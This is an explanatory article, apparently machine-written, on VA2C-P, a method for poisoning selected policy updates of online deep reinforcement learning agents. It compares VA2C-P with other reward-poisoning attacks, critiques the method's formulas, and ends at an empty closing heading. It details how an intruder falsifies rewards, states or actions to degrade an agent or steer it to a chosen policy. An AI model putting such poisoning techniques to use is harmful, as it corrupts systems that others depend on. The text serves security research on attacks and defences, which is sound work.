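# VA2C-P: poisoning selected policy updates in online deep reinforcement learning

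## What the attacker can see, change and aim for

VA2C-P (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Critic Poison) attacks a reinforcement learning agent while it trains. The attacker corrupts the data behind some of the agent's learning steps so that the agent learns a bad policy or one the attacker chose. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of how the environment works, but can intervene only a limited number of times, and does so at the learning steps that look easiest to disturb. Sun, Huo and Huang introduced the method in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) and presented it at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2021. To their knowledge, it was the first practical attack of this kind on deep learning agents that adjust their policy directly.

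### The training loop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each time step, the agent sees a state s (such as the position and speed of a cart) and takes an action a. The environment returns a reward r and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities are called the dynamics. The agent's policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network with parameters θ. The goal of training is to maximize η(π), the expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay.

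The value V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards under its current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent begins with action a. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better a is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Value-based agents such as the deep Q-network (DQN) learn Q and favour the action with the highest Q value. Policy-based agents, which VA2C-P attacks, adjust the policy parameters θ directly. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of attacks and defences, that policy-based agents handle continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, more naturally.

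Online training repeats one cycle K times. In round k the agent acts with its current policy πₖ, stores the resulting states, actions and rewards as a batch, and uses the batch to compute πₖ₊₁. An on-policy learner uses only the batch it has just gathered. The simplest such update, vanilla policy gradient, is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + α · (1/N) Σᵢ [Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)] · [Σₜ rₜ]

where N is the number of episodes in the batch, i runs over those episodes and α is the step size. The first bracket is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the actions of episode i more likely. The second is the total reward of that episode, so well-paid episodes pull harder. More refined algorithms put an estimate of the advantage in place of the raw total, which makes actions likelier if they did better than expected and rarer if they did worse.

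If someone falsifies the rewards, the second bracket is wrong and the parameters move to the wrong place. The harm spreads because the agent gathers its next batch with the damaged policy. An agent that has wrongly learned to avoid part of the environment will rarely go there to collect the accurate data that would correct the mistake. A classifier learning from labelled photographs doesn't have this problem, because what it has learned doesn't affect which photograph it sees next.

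### Poisoning a learner and fooling a finished policy

Most early work on attacking reinforcement learning dealt with policies that had finished training. These test-time attacks leave the policy unchanged, whereas poisoning changes it, so the damage outlasts the attacker. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, illustrate the difference with the video game Pong. A test-time attacker alters a few pixels, and the agent misreads the board and moves its paddle down when it should move up. If the attacker leaves, the agent plays well again. Sun and colleagues give the example of a mouse learning to find cheese in a maze. If someone puts a second piece in the wrong place during training, the mouse still looks for it after it has been removed.

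Sun and colleagues give three reasons why poisoning an online agent is harder than poisoning a supervised learner.

- **The future data do not exist yet.** An attacker on supervised learning usually holds the whole training set and can plan every change before training begins. Against an online agent the attacker can touch only the current batch, although the best change is the one that works in the long run.
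- **The samples depend on one another.** Suppose that in state s₁ the agent can choose a₀ or a₁, and a₁ pays less. A greedy attacker who looks only at the immediate reward lures the agent into a₁. But the path through a₁ eventually reaches a state s₁₀ with a much higher reward, so the attacker has made the agent better by mistake.
- **The dynamics are unknown.** Foresight would ease both of the other problems, but predicting where an action leads takes knowledge of the dynamics. Nor can the attacker go and experiment. In market making, where a trader continually posts buying and selling prices, experiments could be unrealistically expensive. The attacker has to learn about the environment by watching the agent's experience.

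Because samples depend on one another, one wrong action can send an agent into a state from which it never recovers. The same corruption can therefore do more harm than it would to a classifier, but the harm is less predictable, which is a significant drawback for an attacker with a specific goal.

Earlier attacks each avoided at least one of these difficulties by assumption. Ma and colleagues attacked a learner that works from a fixed data set. Their attacker sees all the data before learning starts, knows the learner's algorithm and the model of the environment it will estimate, and alters only the rewards. Under these assumptions, finding a small change to the rewards that achieves the attack is a convex optimisation problem if the learner has finitely many states, and standard software can find the true optimum. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment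 Poisoning*, attacked online learners by changing either the rewards or the dynamics, but their attacker knows the original rewards and dynamics exactly.

Sun and colleagues call both of these attackers "omniscient", meaning that the attacker knows the environment and the learner's model. This is too strong for Rakhsha and colleagues' attacker, who does not know the agent's algorithm or internal parameters and assumes only that the agent's average shortfall against the best policy shrinks towards zero. The label fits the attacker in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) much better. That attacker knows the environment and also reads the agent's table of action values at every step. Under fairly mild conditions, an attacker who adapts to the table can install a target policy in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states,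 while one who ignores it needs exponentially many.

The earlier attack with the most similar assumptions about the attacker's knowledge is Behzadan and Munir's attack on DQN, in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (2017). Their attacker changes the pixels the agent sees but not the game score, and does not know the network's architecture or parameters. The attacker trains a replica of the agent and uses it to design the changes. Behzadan and Munir still assume that the attacker knows the format of the inputs, the reward function and roughly how often the agent refreshes part of its network. Sun and colleagues object that this method treats each action like a label in a classification problem and ignores where the action leads.

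### The threat model

In VA2C-P, the attacker reads each full batch of experience after the agent gathers it and passes on either the true batch or a falsified one, which the agent then uses to update its policy. The attacker can alter the states, actions or rewards, but in the basic version it alters only one of these throughout. Sun and colleagues do not let it alter the markers that show where an episode ended, because they consider such changes easier for a learner to notice and less harmful.

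The attacker pursues one of two goals:

- In non-targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the learner's expected total reward η as low as possible.
- In targeted poisoning, the attacker picks a policy π† in advance and tries to make the distance between the learner's policy and π† as small as possible.

Sun and colleagues argue that non-targeted poisoning is usually harder than targeted poisoning. An attacker with a target policy can directly compute how far the learner is from it. An attacker who only wants low reward must first find out what bad behaviour looks like in an unfamiliar environment, which is about as hard as the agent's own learning problem, and then lead the agent to it. VA2C-P handles this with an adversarial critic, which is the attacker's own estimate of state values, learned from the uncorrupted data.

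Neither version of the attacker knows the environment's dynamics. The white-box attacker knows every batch so far, the learning algorithm and the current policy parameters, so it can simulate the next update before deciding what to do. The black-box attacker cannot read the parameters, so it has to maintain an imitating policy, which it trains on the same batches to stand in for the learner's network.

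The "black-box" attacker knows more than the name suggests. In presenting the algorithm, Sun and colleagues state that this attacker knows which learning algorithm the agent runs, for example PPO or A2C (two widely used policy-gradient methods). The attacker needs this knowledge to simulate a clean update and a poisoned one and compare them. Yet in an appendix they define a "tapping" attacker, their counterpart of the black-box attacker, as one who knows only the batches. Such an attacker could not run VA2C-P as written without first guessing the algorithm, and presumably settings such as the step size and the shape of the network too.

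### Budget and power

The attack budget C, one of two limits on the attacker, caps how many of the K policy updates the attacker may poison. In the experiments with vanilla policy gradient and PPO, the agent trained for 1,000 episodes and updated after each one, so a budget of C = 100 would let the attacker poison a tenth of the updates.

The attack power ε caps the change to any one batch. Sun and colleagues measure that change with a function U, which takes a different form for each kind of data. For a batch of n steps, with a check mark over the falsified quantities, they print:

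- states: U = (1/√n) · Σ ‖s − š‖₂
- continuous actions: U = (1/√n) · Σ ‖a − ǎ‖₂
- discrete actions: U = (1/√n) · (number of actions changed)
- rewards: U = (1/√n) · ‖r − ř‖₂

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. In the reward formula, r is the whole list of rewards, so U is the root-mean-square change per reward.

In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. If an episode lasts 200 steps and ε = 0.1, the list of reward changes can have a length of at most 0.1 × √200 = √2. The attacker can reach this limit by lowering every reward by 0.1, since √(200 × 0.01) = √2, or by setting two rewards to 0 and leaving the rest alone, since √(1 + 1) = √2. The first attack lowers the episode's total reward from 200 to 180, while the second lowers it only to 198.

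For discrete actions, the formula doesn't match the explanation. Sun and colleagues write that in CartPole, where each action is 0 or 1, an attacker with ε = 0.1 can flip up to 10% of the actions in a batch, or 20 out of 200. By the printed formula, 20 flips come to 20/√200, about 1.41, which is fourteen times the limit. The attacker could flip only one action in a batch of 200, and none in a batch of 80, the size they used for A2C. Dividing by n instead of √n gives the 10% figure. They also suggest the average distance per state as a measure for states, which again means dividing by n, so the square root may be a misprint. The choice of divisor makes a large difference to how strong the attacks on states and actions were. With 200 states, ε = 0.1 allows an equal shift in each of 0.1 when dividing by n, but only about 0.007 when dividing by √n.

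Even with the formulas settled, how much a given ε matters depends on the task. A change of 0.1 is a tenth of a CartPole reward but could be trivial in a task where each reward is in the hundreds.

### How realistic the assumptions are

Sun and colleagues use a recommender system to motivate the choice between poisoning states, actions and rewards. The state describes the user, the action is the recommended item, and the reward is the user's click. An attacker might fake or block clicks, raise a teenager's recorded age so that the system learns to make unsuitable recommendations, or add a fake item to the recommendations.

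Rewards are the easiest of these to reach from outside, since anyone with a few accounts can produce fake clicks. Zhang and colleagues cite the chatbot Tay, which Twitter users corrupted soon after its release by deliberately teaching it racist and misogynistic remarks. But those users saw only a small part of the data the system was learning from, while a VA2C-P attacker must read the complete batch and then edit it, which nobody can do by clicking. The realistic attacker is an intruder in the data pipeline, between the logs and the training code. An intruder could also shift each reward by 0.1, which is impossible for a user who can only click or not click. The attack cannot work on an agent that updates after every step, because there is no finished batch to edit, as Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) point out in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

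Altered actions are the least plausible. A learner chooses its own actions, so it can easily detect changes to the stored copies, as Sun and colleagues concede. They argue that the attacker could get the same effect by interfering with the action as the agent carries it out, for instance by pushing on a self-driving car's steering wheel so that a turn of 90 degrees becomes 100. The two are equivalent at any single step, but the attacker in VA2C-P as described can't use this method, because it chooses its changes after seeing the whole batch, when the actions have already been carried out.

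The assumption that the attacker does not know the dynamics is sound, since even the company running a recommender does not know exactly how its users will react. Knowing the algorithm is a moderate demand, because many teams use a handful of published methods. White-box access adds less than it seems to, because an intruder who can rewrite training batches may well be able to read the network's parameters too. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* presents an attack, U2, that assumes much less. Its attacker starts with no knowledge of the learner or the environment and observes only the learner's actions, yet the attack provably comes close to the best white-box attack. However, U2's attacker faces a sequence of agents, while VA2C-P's has a single training run in which to learn about the environment and carry out the attack.

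## How the attack chooses which updates to poison and what to change

The attacker must decide which of the K policy updates to poison, up to the attack budget C, and how to change each of those batches within the attack power ε. Sun and colleagues write both decisions as one optimisation problem, Problem (Q). An attacker who does not know the dynamics cannot solve it, so VA2C-P solves a simpler problem at each update and uses a ranking rule to choose which updates to poison within the budget.

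### The full problem and its greedy version

Let Oⱼ be the batch the agent gathers in round j, Ǒⱼ the batch the attacker passes on, and f the learning algorithm, which turns a policy and a batch into the next policy. Let L be the attacker's loss, which is η in non-targeted poisoning and the distance to π† in targeted poisoning. If every future policy counts equally, the attacker in round k wants to

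minimise Σⱼ L(π̌ⱼ₊₁) over j = k, …, K

under three conditions:

- The learner trains on what it receives, so π̌ⱼ₊₁ = f(π̌ⱼ, Ǒⱼ).
- No batch changes by more than the attack power, so U(Oⱼ, Ǒⱼ) ≤ ε.
- The attacker changes at most C batches over the whole run.

This is a two-level problem because the learner is optimising too. At each update, the learner tries to find the policy that scores best on the latest batch, so the attacker must work out what the learner would learn from a falsified batch to judge it. Attackers on supervised learners have the same difficulty, but an online agent uses each poisoned policy to gather the next batch, so the attacker would have to work out every later batch and update as well.

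Knowing the dynamics would make those predictions possible, but Sun and colleagues point out that the problem would still be NP-hard when C is much smaller than K, so nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. There are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose 100 updates out of 1,000. An attacker who doesn't know the dynamics could train a model of the environment in advance and use it to predict future batches, but this could take a great deal of computation, and VA2C-P doesn't use such a model.

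*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) treats the poisoning of a sequential learner as a control problem, in which the attacker plans for the long-term effects of its injections. The attacker watches the training samples and the learner's model, and plans using either model-based optimal control or deep reinforcement learning. On synthetic and real data, both methods came close to the best possible attack. But an attacker needs experience to learn to plan by reinforcement learning, and the VA2C-P attacker has only a single training run.

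VA2C-P therefore drops the sum over future rounds and uses a simpler Problem (P), in which the attacker looks for the Ǒₖ that minimises L(π̌ₖ₊₁), the loss right after the coming update. This greedy method can miss attacks that do more damage over time. Suppose one falsified batch would lower the agent's score by 30 points after the next update, but the agent would recover one update later. Another would lower the score by only 10 points per update, but would do so for 50 updates by keeping the agent away from a rewarding part of the environment. The greedy attacker would choose the first batch, even though the second would reduce the agent's total score by about 500 points.

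Sun and colleagues prove that the greedy solution is always feasible for the full problem, meaning that it never breaks the attacker's limits. They assume a deterministic environment and an attacker who may poison every update. Each greedy change stays within ε, and the same argument applies to the next batch the learner gathers. The result is modest, since leaving every batch unchanged is also feasible.

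The greedy solution is not always optimal. For two rounds, Sun and colleagues derive a necessary condition for it to be optimal. The gradient of the agent's reward after the coming update, taken with respect to the falsified rewards, must be proportional to the same gradient for its reward after the following update. This comparison ignores how the falsified rewards affect which rewards the agent collects between the two updates. The formal statement requires the gradients to be equal, but the proof establishes only proportionality. The attacker cannot check the condition in advance because the next batch doesn't exist yet. It can check afterwards whether an earlier change is likely to have been a good one, although the algorithm includes no such step.

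### Choosing the change

The attacker works out how to change a batch before deciding whether to use the change, because it can only find out how fragile an update is by preparing an attack on it. The explanation below describes the non-targeted attack on rewards.

To prepare that attack, the attacker must estimate how much reward a policy would earn before the agent has run it, using only data from the current policy. Importance sampling does this by reweighting that data. If the current policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.6, the action counts 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 times. Weighting whole episodes this way gives very noisy estimates, because an episode's weight is the product of its actions' weights. If the new policy makes each of 200 actions 2% more likely, the episode's weight is 1.02²⁰⁰, or about 52, and that single episode can dominate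 the estimate.

VA2C-P reduces the noise by weighting each step separately and by comparing each result with what the attacker expected. The expectation comes from the adversarial critic, a neural network V. The learner may have a value network of its own, but that network trains on falsified data and usually ends up less accurate than the attacker's. The estimated loss for a batch of n steps is

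L ≈ (1/n) Σₜ [π̌(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)] · [Gₜ − V(sₜ)]

where π is the current policy, π̌ is the policy that the poisoned update would produce, and Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … adds up the true rewards from step t onwards. The second bracket estimates the advantage of the action. Suppose the agent pushed the cart left with probability 0.5 and earned 5 less than the critic predicted. If the policy stays the same, this step adds −5 to the sum. If the poisoned update would raise the probability of that push to 0.6, the step adds −6. The attacker lowers the loss by making the learner repeat its mistakes and avoid its successes.

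The weights account for the change in the agent's actions but not for the change in the states it will reach. The estimate is therefore reliable only when the poisoned policy stays close to the current one.

The attacker uses projected gradient descent to find the best falsified rewards. Starting from the true rewards, it computes how the estimated loss changes with each reward, then moves all the rewards a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the total change exceeds ε, the attacker shrinks it to ε. It repeats this until the loss settles or it reaches a set number of passes.

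For vanilla policy gradient, there is a formula for how the new parameters respond to the reward at step t:

∂θₖ₊₁/∂rₜ ∝ Σⱼ γᵗ⁻ʲ ∇ log π(aⱼ | sⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, t

Lowering the reward at step t therefore reduces the credit given to every action up to that step, especially the latest ones. The formula comes from a common variant of the algorithm that credits each action only with the rewards that follow it. In the simplest version, every action in an episode is credited with the episode's total reward. With that version and only one episode per batch, an attacker who poisons rewards could change the size of the parameter update or reverse it, but could not otherwise change its direction.

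More complicated learners such as PPO have no such formula, because each update is the result of an optimisation. The attacker instead estimates the gradient numerically, one reward at a time. It adds a small amount Δ to the reward, simulates the learner's whole update, recomputes the loss and divides the change in loss by Δ.

This takes a lot of computing. A batch with 200 rewards needs 200 simulated updates per pass, so ten passes need about 2,000 per real update. The attacker has to run these even for updates it then leaves alone. Over 1,000 updates, that is about two million simulations, or fewer if the budget runs out early. Poisoning states would take more simulations, 800 per pass, because each CartPole state has four numbers. The attacker can run the simulations within a pass in parallel, but if it can't finish before the learner's batch is due, the delay could reveal the attack.

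### Choosing the update

Sun and colleagues measure how easy an update is to disturb by its stability radius, the smallest attack power that can move the resulting policy by more than a set amount δ. They took the idea from learning theory, where stability describes how much an algorithm's output changes when its input changes slightly. If π′ = f(π, O) is the policy after a clean update and π̌′ = f(π, Ǒ) is the policy after a poisoned one, then

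φ(δ) = the smallest ε for which some Ǒ has U(O, Ǒ) ≤ ε and d(π′, π̌′) > δ

Here d is the policy discrepancy, the distance between the two policies' action probabilities in the state where they differ most. A common measure of this distance is total variation. With two actions, it is the difference between the policies' probabilities of taking either action, so a policy that goes left with probability 0.7 and one that goes left with probability 0.6 are 0.1 apart. An update with a small radius is vulnerable.

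Sun and colleagues also define a radius for a whole algorithm in a given environment. It is the smallest radius over all the policies the learner might have and all the batches it might gather, so one fragile update is enough to make it small. This measure suits an attacker who can wait for the most fragile update.

The link from policy change to lost reward is their Proposition 2. If the attack power is below the stability radius, and total variation is the distance, the poisoned update lowers the expected total reward by at most

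4δ²γA / (1 − γ)² + 2δ Σₛ g(s) · maxₐ |A(s, a)|

where A on its own is the largest advantage, in absolute size, of any action in any state, and g(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the clean policy, with later visits discounted. The quadratic term covers the chance that the poisoned policy leads to different states. The linear term covers worse actions in the states that the clean policy would have visited anyway. The discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the linear term is at most 2δA/(1 − γ).

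With γ = 0.99, the value used in all the experiments, the bound works out as follows.

| δ | Quadratic term | Linear term (at most) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 396A | 20A | 416A |
| 0.01 | 3.96A | 2A | 5.96A |
| 0.001 | 0.04A | 0.2A | 0.24A |

The linear term is larger when δ is below about 0.005, but Sun and colleagues leave it out in the main text, where they summarise the bound as O(δ²γ(1 − γ)⁻²A). Under that summary, making the policy change ten times smaller reduces the limit on harm to a hundredth, whereas under the full bound the limit falls only to about a tenth when δ is small.

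The bound is also loose. In a CartPole episode of 200 steps, the total discounted reward cannot exceed about 87. At δ = 0.1, the bound is therefore uninformative when the largest advantage exceeds roughly 0.2, a fifth of the reward for one step.

Proposition 2 limits the harm from small policy changes but doesn't guarantee that large ones do harm. It supports skipping updates where an attack would barely change the policy. To justify attacking the updates where the policy would change most, Sun and colleagues assume that the largest advantage stays roughly stable during training, and argue that a larger policy change could then cause a larger drop in reward. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't follow from the proposition.

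At each update, the attacker prepares its best attack with power ε, simulates the clean and the poisoned update, and records the discrepancy between the results. This avoids computing the stability radius, which would require searching through all possible falsified batches. The attacker then compares the new discrepancy with all the earlier ones and poisons the update if the discrepancy is in the top (C − c)/(K − k) of the list, where c is the number of attacks already used. This fraction is the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining updates.

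Suppose there are K = 1,000 updates and the attacker can poison C = 100 of them. If it has used 20 attacks by update 200, it has 80 left for the remaining 800 updates, so it poisons an update only if the discrepancy is in the top 10% so far. If it had already used 60, it would have 40 left and would poison only those in the top 5%. If it had used only 20 by update 800, it would poison any in the top 40%.

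The rule works well if discrepancies fluctuate around a steady level, but badly if they trend up or down. If they rose steadily throughout training, each new one would be the highest yet, and the attacker would spend its whole budget on the first 100 updates, which are the least vulnerable. If they fell steadily, no new discrepancy would rank high, so the attacker would wait until about update 900, when the remaining budget matched the remaining updates. It would then poison the last 100, again the least vulnerable. Real discrepancies are noisy, so neither extreme is likely, but if the learner's policy settles down over time, the attacker could still save too much of its budget for late, less vulnerable updates.

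The definition measures the difference between two policies at the state where they differ most, while the algorithm averages the difference over the states in the batch. Suppose a poisoned update completely reverses the policy in one of 200 visited states and changes nothing elsewhere. The maximum difference is 1, but the average is only 0.005. An update that shifts the policy by 0.05 in every state has a maximum and an average of 0.05, so the attacker ranks it ten times higher, although by the definition it is twenty times smaller. Averaging is practical because nobody can search every state of a continuous environment, and a change in a state the agent never visits does no harm. But Proposition 2 is about the maximum and doesn't carry over to the average.

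A bigger concern is that the attacker ranks updates by how far the policy moves, not by how much reward the agent loses. A large change in the policy barely affects the reward when the pole is upright and still, because pushing left or right makes little difference there, but a small change can end the episode when the pole is about to fall. The ranking does take some account of reward, because the attacker has already designed each change to lower it. But the search for that change also produces estimates of the reward after the clean update and after the poisoned one, so the attacker could rank updates by the difference without extra computation. The estimates may be too noisy for this to work better, particularly early in training when the critic has seen little data, but it is the obvious alternative to test.

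### One round of the algorithm

For a white-box attacker, a round goes like this:

1. The attacker stops for good if it has spent its budget. Otherwise it reads the batch the agent has just gathered.
2. It trains the adversarial critic on the true batch.
3. It copies the learner's parameters into its imitating policy, which it uses for simulations.
4. It simulates the clean update.
5. It searches for the most damaging batch within ε and simulates the poisoned update.
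6. It measures the policy discrepancy between the two results and adds it to the list.
7. If the discrepancy ranks high enough, the attacker passes on the falsified batch and counts one attack. If not, it passes on the true batch.

A black-box attacker cannot do step 3, so it updates its imitating policy alongside the learner's. The imitating policy takes the poisoned update after an attack and the clean update after a clean round. The November 2020 preprint gave a different threshold in step 7 and swapped these two cases, so the imitating policy followed the update the learner did not make.

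The imitating policy can drift away from the real one. The two networks may start from different random parameters, and the imitating policy trains on actions it might not have chosen, because the learner gathers every batch with its own policy. The importance weights are also less accurate, because the attacker has to divide by the imitating policy's probabilities instead of the learner's. Sun and colleagues rely on transferability, the tendency of an attack designed for one network to work on a similar one, which Behzadan and Munir had used against DQN.

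For targeted poisoning, the attacker changes only the loss, replacing the estimated reward with the distance between the poisoned policy and the target policy π†. This loss requires neither the critic nor the importance weights. The attacker still chooses which updates to poison by the distance between the policies that the clean and poisoned updates would produce, although it could just as easily measure how much closer each attack would bring the learner to π†.

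## What the experiments and later comparisons showed

Sun and colleagues tested VA2C-P on tasks from Gym, a public collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. The tasks included CartPole, as well as Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, in which simulated robots learn to move forwards. They attacked vanilla policy gradient (VPG), PPO, A2C and ACKTR, a relative of A2C that uses curvature information to scale its steps. Each algorithm used a small policy network with two layers of 64 units.

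All four learners made 1,000 updates. A2C and ACKTR updated every 80 steps, so they trained for only 80,000 steps, which is short for the robot tasks. Xu and colleagues trained their learners for 600,000 steps because they wanted them to converge. The A2C and ACKTR experiments on robots therefore mainly show how the attack affects early learning.

The score is the average reward per episode over all of training, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that learns slowly from one that learns a bad policy. Suppose one agent earns nothing for 500 episodes and then 200 points in each of the next 500, while another earns 100 points in every episode. Both average 100, but the first ends with a much better policy. A low score shows that the attack reduced the agent's reward during training, but not how bad the final policy was.

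### Designing the change and choosing the moment

Sun and colleagues compared VA2C-P with no attack and with two simpler attacks. The random attack picks C updates at random and shifts their rewards by ε in a random direction. AC-P also picks its updates at random, but computes the changes the same way VA2C-P does. Comparing AC-P with the random attack tests whether the design of the changes matters, and comparing VA2C-P with AC-P tests whether it matters which updates are poisoned.

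AC-P and VA2C-P both lowered the reward more than the random attack did, so the design of the attack clearly mattered. Both did more harm as the budget grew, while the random attack showed no consistent trend. In videos that Sun and colleagues released of A2C learning the Hopper task, random poisoning had almost no visible effect, while VA2C-P with the same budget kept the robot from hopping forwards. The evidence that timing mattered is weaker, because VA2C-P beat AC-P in most cases but not all.

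The random attack is easy to beat. VPG's update is linear in the rewards, so reward shifts with no preferred direction cancel out on average and only make learning noisier.

Xu and colleagues prove that a random attack can fail even if it always shifts the reward in the same direction. Their attacker adds a fixed amount to the reward at randomly chosen steps, which on average changes a policy's total reward in proportion to the length of its episodes. In HalfCheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps however badly the robot moves, so all policies gain or lose the same amount on average and the best one stays the best.

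The attack also fails if it adds reward in a task where better policies last longer. Suppose CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, and a good policy balances the pole for 200 steps while a bad one lasts 20. A bonus averaging 0.1 per step raises their totals to 220 and 22, which widens the gap. A penalty of the same size lowers them to 180 and 18, so the good policy still earns more. Falling quickly becomes better only when the average penalty exceeds 1 per step. Xu and colleagues' proof assumes a learner that reliably finds a near-optimal policy, so the attack might still delay learning.

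In some experiments, random poisoning improved the learner's performance. An early version of Sun and colleagues' paper reports that ACKTR obtained three times as much reward on Hopper under random attack as with clean data, and that PPO on Hopper and ACKTR on Walker also improved. Their explanation is that a false reward may lead an agent to try an action that turns out to work well, whereas a mislabelled photograph always teaches a classifier something false.

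That is plausible, but luck may account for part of the effect, because results on Hopper vary widely between runs. In one of Xu and colleagues' Hopper experiments, ten runs with identical settings had an average best score of 2,220 and a spread of 1,134. They call the spread a variance, but it is probably a standard deviation, given its size.

### Does the timing rule find fragile updates?

Sun and colleagues also measured how far an attack of fixed power would move the policy at each update of an unpoisoned run. This policy discrepancy fell as training went on, so early updates were easier to disturb than late ones. They suggest that a learner becomes less sensitive to its inputs as it gains experience.

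This is a problem for the ranking rule, because falling discrepancies make the attacker save its budget for late updates, which are harder to disturb. VA2C-P still beat AC-P in most cases, perhaps because the discrepancies fluctuated enough for the rule to find easily disturbed updates throughout training. Another possible explanation is that late attacks do more harm because the agent has more reward to lose by then.

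The comparison with AC-P can't distinguish between these explanations, because AC-P spreads its attacks evenly over the run, while VA2C-P may concentrate them at certain stages. A better control would divide training into, say, ten stages and poison as many randomly chosen updates in each stage as VA2C-P did. If VA2C-P still did more harm, its choice of individual updates would explain the difference.

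Another natural control would poison the first C updates, which are the easiest to disturb but leave the learner the rest of training to recover. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this, an attack that reverses the sign of every reward until its budget runs out. With enough budget to corrupt 1% of the training steps, the attack stops near the start of training. Such early corruption can do lasting damage, but not reliably. On Hopper, the best policy that the learner TD3 found scored 3,157, compared with 3,502 without an attack, while another learner, SAC, did slightly better under attack. On HalfCheetah, the best scores fell by about a fifth.

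In the discrepancy measurements, the same learner was also more vulnerable on Walker than on CartPole, and PPO was more vulnerable than the simpler VPG. Sun and colleagues compare the difference between PPO and VPG to supervised learning, where more accurate classifiers are often less robust. Another possible explanation is that PPO makes several passes over each batch, so its policy can move further per update whether or not someone has altered the data.

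### Target policies and off-policy learners

Sun and colleagues report that, in targeted poisoning, VA2C-P can bring agents to a chosen policy within a limited budget. As a baseline, they adapted Behzadan and Munir's attack on DQN, which uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way of fooling image classifiers. At each step, the FGSM attacker looks up the action that the target policy would take in the agent's next state. It then raises or lowers each number in that state by ε, whichever makes the agent more likely to choose that action. They let this attacker read the agent's parameters to make the baseline stronger.

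At the same ε, the FGSM attacker may also make larger changes than VA2C-P. Shifting each of the four numbers in a CartPole state by ε moves the state a Euclidean distance of 2ε. Under the more generous reading of the power limit, VA2C-P can move states by at most ε on average.

The baseline is at a disadvantage, though, because when it tricks the agent into taking the target action, the agent still receives the true reward. If that reward is low, the update makes the action less likely. VA2C-P instead simulates the update and searches for data that would move the policy towards the target. Comparing the two therefore tests whether an attack on learning should account for the learning step, and a negative result would be surprising.

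Sun and colleagues also tried VA2C-P on SAC, an off-policy learner that stores its experience and trains on samples drawn from the whole history. They report that the attack significantly reduced SAC's reward at ε = 0.6. But the attacker poisoned every update (C/K = 1), so the experiment did not test the choice of when to attack. The attacker also had to alter each sample after SAC had drawn it and before SAC trained on it, which required access to the internals of the training code. An attacker who can reach only the stored data could still alter or insert entries, but would not know when the learner would use them.

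The experiments show that poisoning only part of the training run does harm, and that the harm grows as the attacker poisons more of it. Well-designed changes are much more effective than random ones. The experiments give only moderate support to the claim that poisoning a few carefully chosen updates does more harm than poisoning the same number chosen at random.

### Penalising the same actions throughout training

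Xu and colleagues object that VA2C-P works only on on-policy learners, takes more computing than the training itself, and requires the attacker to know the learning algorithm and see a whole batch before choosing its changes. All but the first of these objections are fair. The SAC experiment shows that the first is too strong, although the attack needs deeper access there.

Their own attacks avoid all four problems by not simulating the learner. The attacker chooses a policy π† before training starts and changes the rewards by a fixed rule. At each step, the attacker needs only the current state, action and reward.

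In the action-evasion attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the agent's action matches what π† would do in that state, so the agent learns to avoid those actions. Continuous actions count as a match if they are within a set distance of each other. Xu and colleagues give the example of a maze in which only one direction at each crossroads leads to the exit. If the attacker picks a forbidden direction at random in every position, it will probably forbid the correct one at some crossroads, and the agent will never get out.

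This works less well in an open space, because the agent can find a path that avoids the forbidden moves. The action-inducing attack is meant for such cases. The attacker generates a random policy π† and penalises every action that does *not* match it, so the agent learns to follow π† and wanders about.

Both attacks become cheap once they start to work, because an agent that has learned to avoid the penalties rarely triggers them. Xu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner strays from the best available actions on at most a fraction δ of its T training steps. For discrete actions, and with a large enough penalty, the expected number of corrupted steps C satisfies

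C ≤ (1 − p) · δT + pT

With T = 600,000 and δ = p = 0.01, the attacker corrupts at most 11,940 steps, or about 2%. "Best" means best under the falsified rewards, because the agent learns from those.

Their results on Hopper show how the damage depends on the budget. The scores below are the best that any policy reached during training, averaged over 10 runs. Without an attack, TD3 reached 3,502 and SAC 3,496.

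| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random timing | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC, random timing | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

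Action evasion barely affected either learner at 0.1% and almost completely stopped both from learning at 2%. The result at 2% is strong evidence of harm, because a single good policy at any point in training would have produced a high score. But Xu and colleagues mention that the attacks failed against one version of DQN on LunarLander, a task where the agent must land a spacecraft.

A budget of 1% here is not comparable with a VA2C-P budget of 1% of updates, because Xu and colleagues count single steps. On Hopper, they allowed the reward at each poisoned step to change by up to 25 points, although the best policies earn only about 4 points per step. VA2C-P can alter every reward in a batch it poisons, but ε limits the size of the changes.

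### The direct comparison

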